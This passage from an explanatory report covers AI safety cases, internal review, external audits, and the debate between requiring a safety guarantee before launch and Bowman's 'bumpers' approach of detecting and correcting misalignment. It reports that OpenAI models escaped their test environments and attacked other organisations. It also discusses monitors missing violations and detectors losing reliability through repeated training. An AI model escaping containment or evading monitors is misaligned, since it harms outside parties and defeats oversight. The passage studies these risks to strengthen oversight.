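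A related method, the dynamic safety case, connects those events to live data. As Lee and colleagues describe it, the developer attaches a measurable indicator to each claim, so a change in it shows which part of the argument needs attention. The library could attach an indicator to its assumption that at most 1 per cent of requests fall outside the envelope. If a weekly audit finds a higher share, software marks the affected part of the failure budget as out of date, so the library knows which tests to repeat.

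The method can detect that an assumption has failed only if someone thought to measure that assumption. For example, an indicator that tracks the language of requests will not change if staff start giving the agent a new kind of task, still in English.

### Who checks

Under OpenAI's September guidelines, the first checks come from inside the company. Reportedly, someone from another team looks for holes in the safety case and separately estimates the risk in a dissent report, and the training team has to reply. Senior leaders, including the head of research or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can stop the training run. The leaders responsible for the run answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. Internal oversight bodies can read the safety case, and auditors get enough access to verify its contents.

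Several vetoes are better than one if the reviewers notice different problems. But the reviewers work for the same company, read the same document and face the same launch date, so their mistakes may coincide, as those of stacked monitors do. *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), a New York Times investigation carried by The Straits Times in September, describes two employees who found a weakness and warned executives about it months before OpenAI's models escaped their test environments and attacked other organisations. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to keep the releases on time, and the employees had no power to stop the work. The company says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems.

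SB 53 gives such employees some protection by forbidding retaliation against those who report serious dangers. It does not require an outside audit. A company must disclose how far it used independent evaluators, but it may have used none. The EU Code calls for independent evaluation before release, with exceptions, and for the resulting report to go to the AI Office.

In the United States, outside audits are about to begin under a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire external auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The auditors are due a month before the standards, so at first they will have to check companies mainly against the companies'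 own rules.

An audit of internal controls also covers less than a safety guarantee does. An auditor can confirm that a dissent report exists, that three leaders signed the case and that an unanswered alert pauses a run. A company could pass all of these checks even if its monitors missed half of all violations. To check the guarantee, the auditor would also need to test the monitors, or at least examine how the company measured their miss rates.

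Proposals differ on who should employ the assessors. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommended that governments support a market of independent assessors and consider using safety cases to judge compliance with future rules. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) questions a frontier developer's policy blueprint that also relies on private assessors. It argues that a government body could be faster to set up and more independent, since there are only about five frontier companies to examine. A private assessor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient, though a government body would have to compete with AI companies for the same few experts. The critique also notes that liability for severe harm would attach consequences to the other duties, but the blueprint mentions it only as a principle.

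OpenAI has said it will work with other frontier companies on voluntary standards, with or without government support, and will argue for compatible international rules on when development should slow or stop. Common standards would at least make companies' claims comparable. If each company defines its own tiers, one may call a risk "acceptable" that another would reject.

### A guarantee first, or repeated correction

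The people who want better safety cases disagree about whether a developer should have to finish one before going ahead.

David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, left the company in 2026 and called for rigour like that of a nuclear plant. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), he thinks AI companies are not "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI rushes from one launch to the next too quickly to take enough care. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its practices.

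The best reason to require the argument before launch is that some failures cannot be undone. A company can retrain a model that gave bad advice, but it cannot take back a weapon design or recover a model that has copied itself to other people's computers. The requirement also means that the people who want the launch must show that it is safe enough, and a weak argument leads to a delay. Otherwise, a worried employee must show that the launch is dangerous, usually against a deadline.

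A strict version of the rule could cause a very long delay, because it would stop frontier development until somebody invents a method that can bound the rate of catastrophic failures for a general-purpose model at high confidence. The earlier sections found no such method. Some of the rule's supporters would welcome the delay. A looser version risks producing documents that nobody believes. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case had been completed the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review concluded that the people who wrote it had missed the hazard that destroyed the aircraft, and had assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway because of its long record.

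Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, argues in his 2025 post *Putting up Bumpers* that developers should instead aim to detect and correct misalignment, because he does not expect a high-confidence argument for the safety of the first human-level systems to arrive in time. Developers would use many different checks, such as examining the model's internals, testing it in staged situations and monitoring its work. Bowman compares these checks to the bumpers that keep a child's badly aimed bowling ball out of the gutter. When one check gives a warning, the developers go back to an earlier stage of training, change something and try again.

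An advantage of this approach is that developers can start now and learn something from every real warning about how misalignment arises. It also fits the way they work, since they already train models in stages and keep earlier versions.

The chance of ending up with a misaligned model depends on how often training goes wrong as well as on how good the detectors are. Suppose half of all training attempts produce a misaligned model, and the bumpers catch 90 per cent of those and never reject a good one. Out of 1,000 attempts, 500 good models and 50 misaligned ones pass, so a company that keeps trying until a model passes will end up with a misaligned one about 9 per cent of the time. If nine attempts in ten go wrong, 100 good models and 90 misaligned ones pass, and the figure rises to 47 per cent. Nobody knows how often training will go wrong for future models.

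Repeated correction can also make the detectors less reliable, because developers who keep adjusting the training until the warnings stop may select a model on which the detectors no longer work. Bowman's approach therefore works best when developers look for the cause of a warning and keep some tests out of the training process. Similarly, OpenAI's September guidelines recommend that after a serious incident, researchers rerun parts of the training with particular elements removed to find out what produced the behaviour.

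The most serious drawback of the approach is that it accepts some failures as the way to learn. That is reasonable when the sandbox contains the model, but OpenAI's models reached other organisations' systems during testing, and the people affected had not agreed to take part.

A developer can make a guarantee about the bumpers even when it cannot make one about the model. For example, it could claim that its monitors will detect a forbidden action and halt the run within ten minutes, with at most a 1 per cent chance of failure. Outside testers could plant about 300 forbidden actions at times the developer doesn't know. If the monitors stopped every one in time, the zero-failure rule would support the claim at 95 per cent confidence, but only for violations like the planted ones. The guarantee would not cover how often the model attempts forbidden actions, and the sandbox would have to contain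 any damage during those ten minutes.
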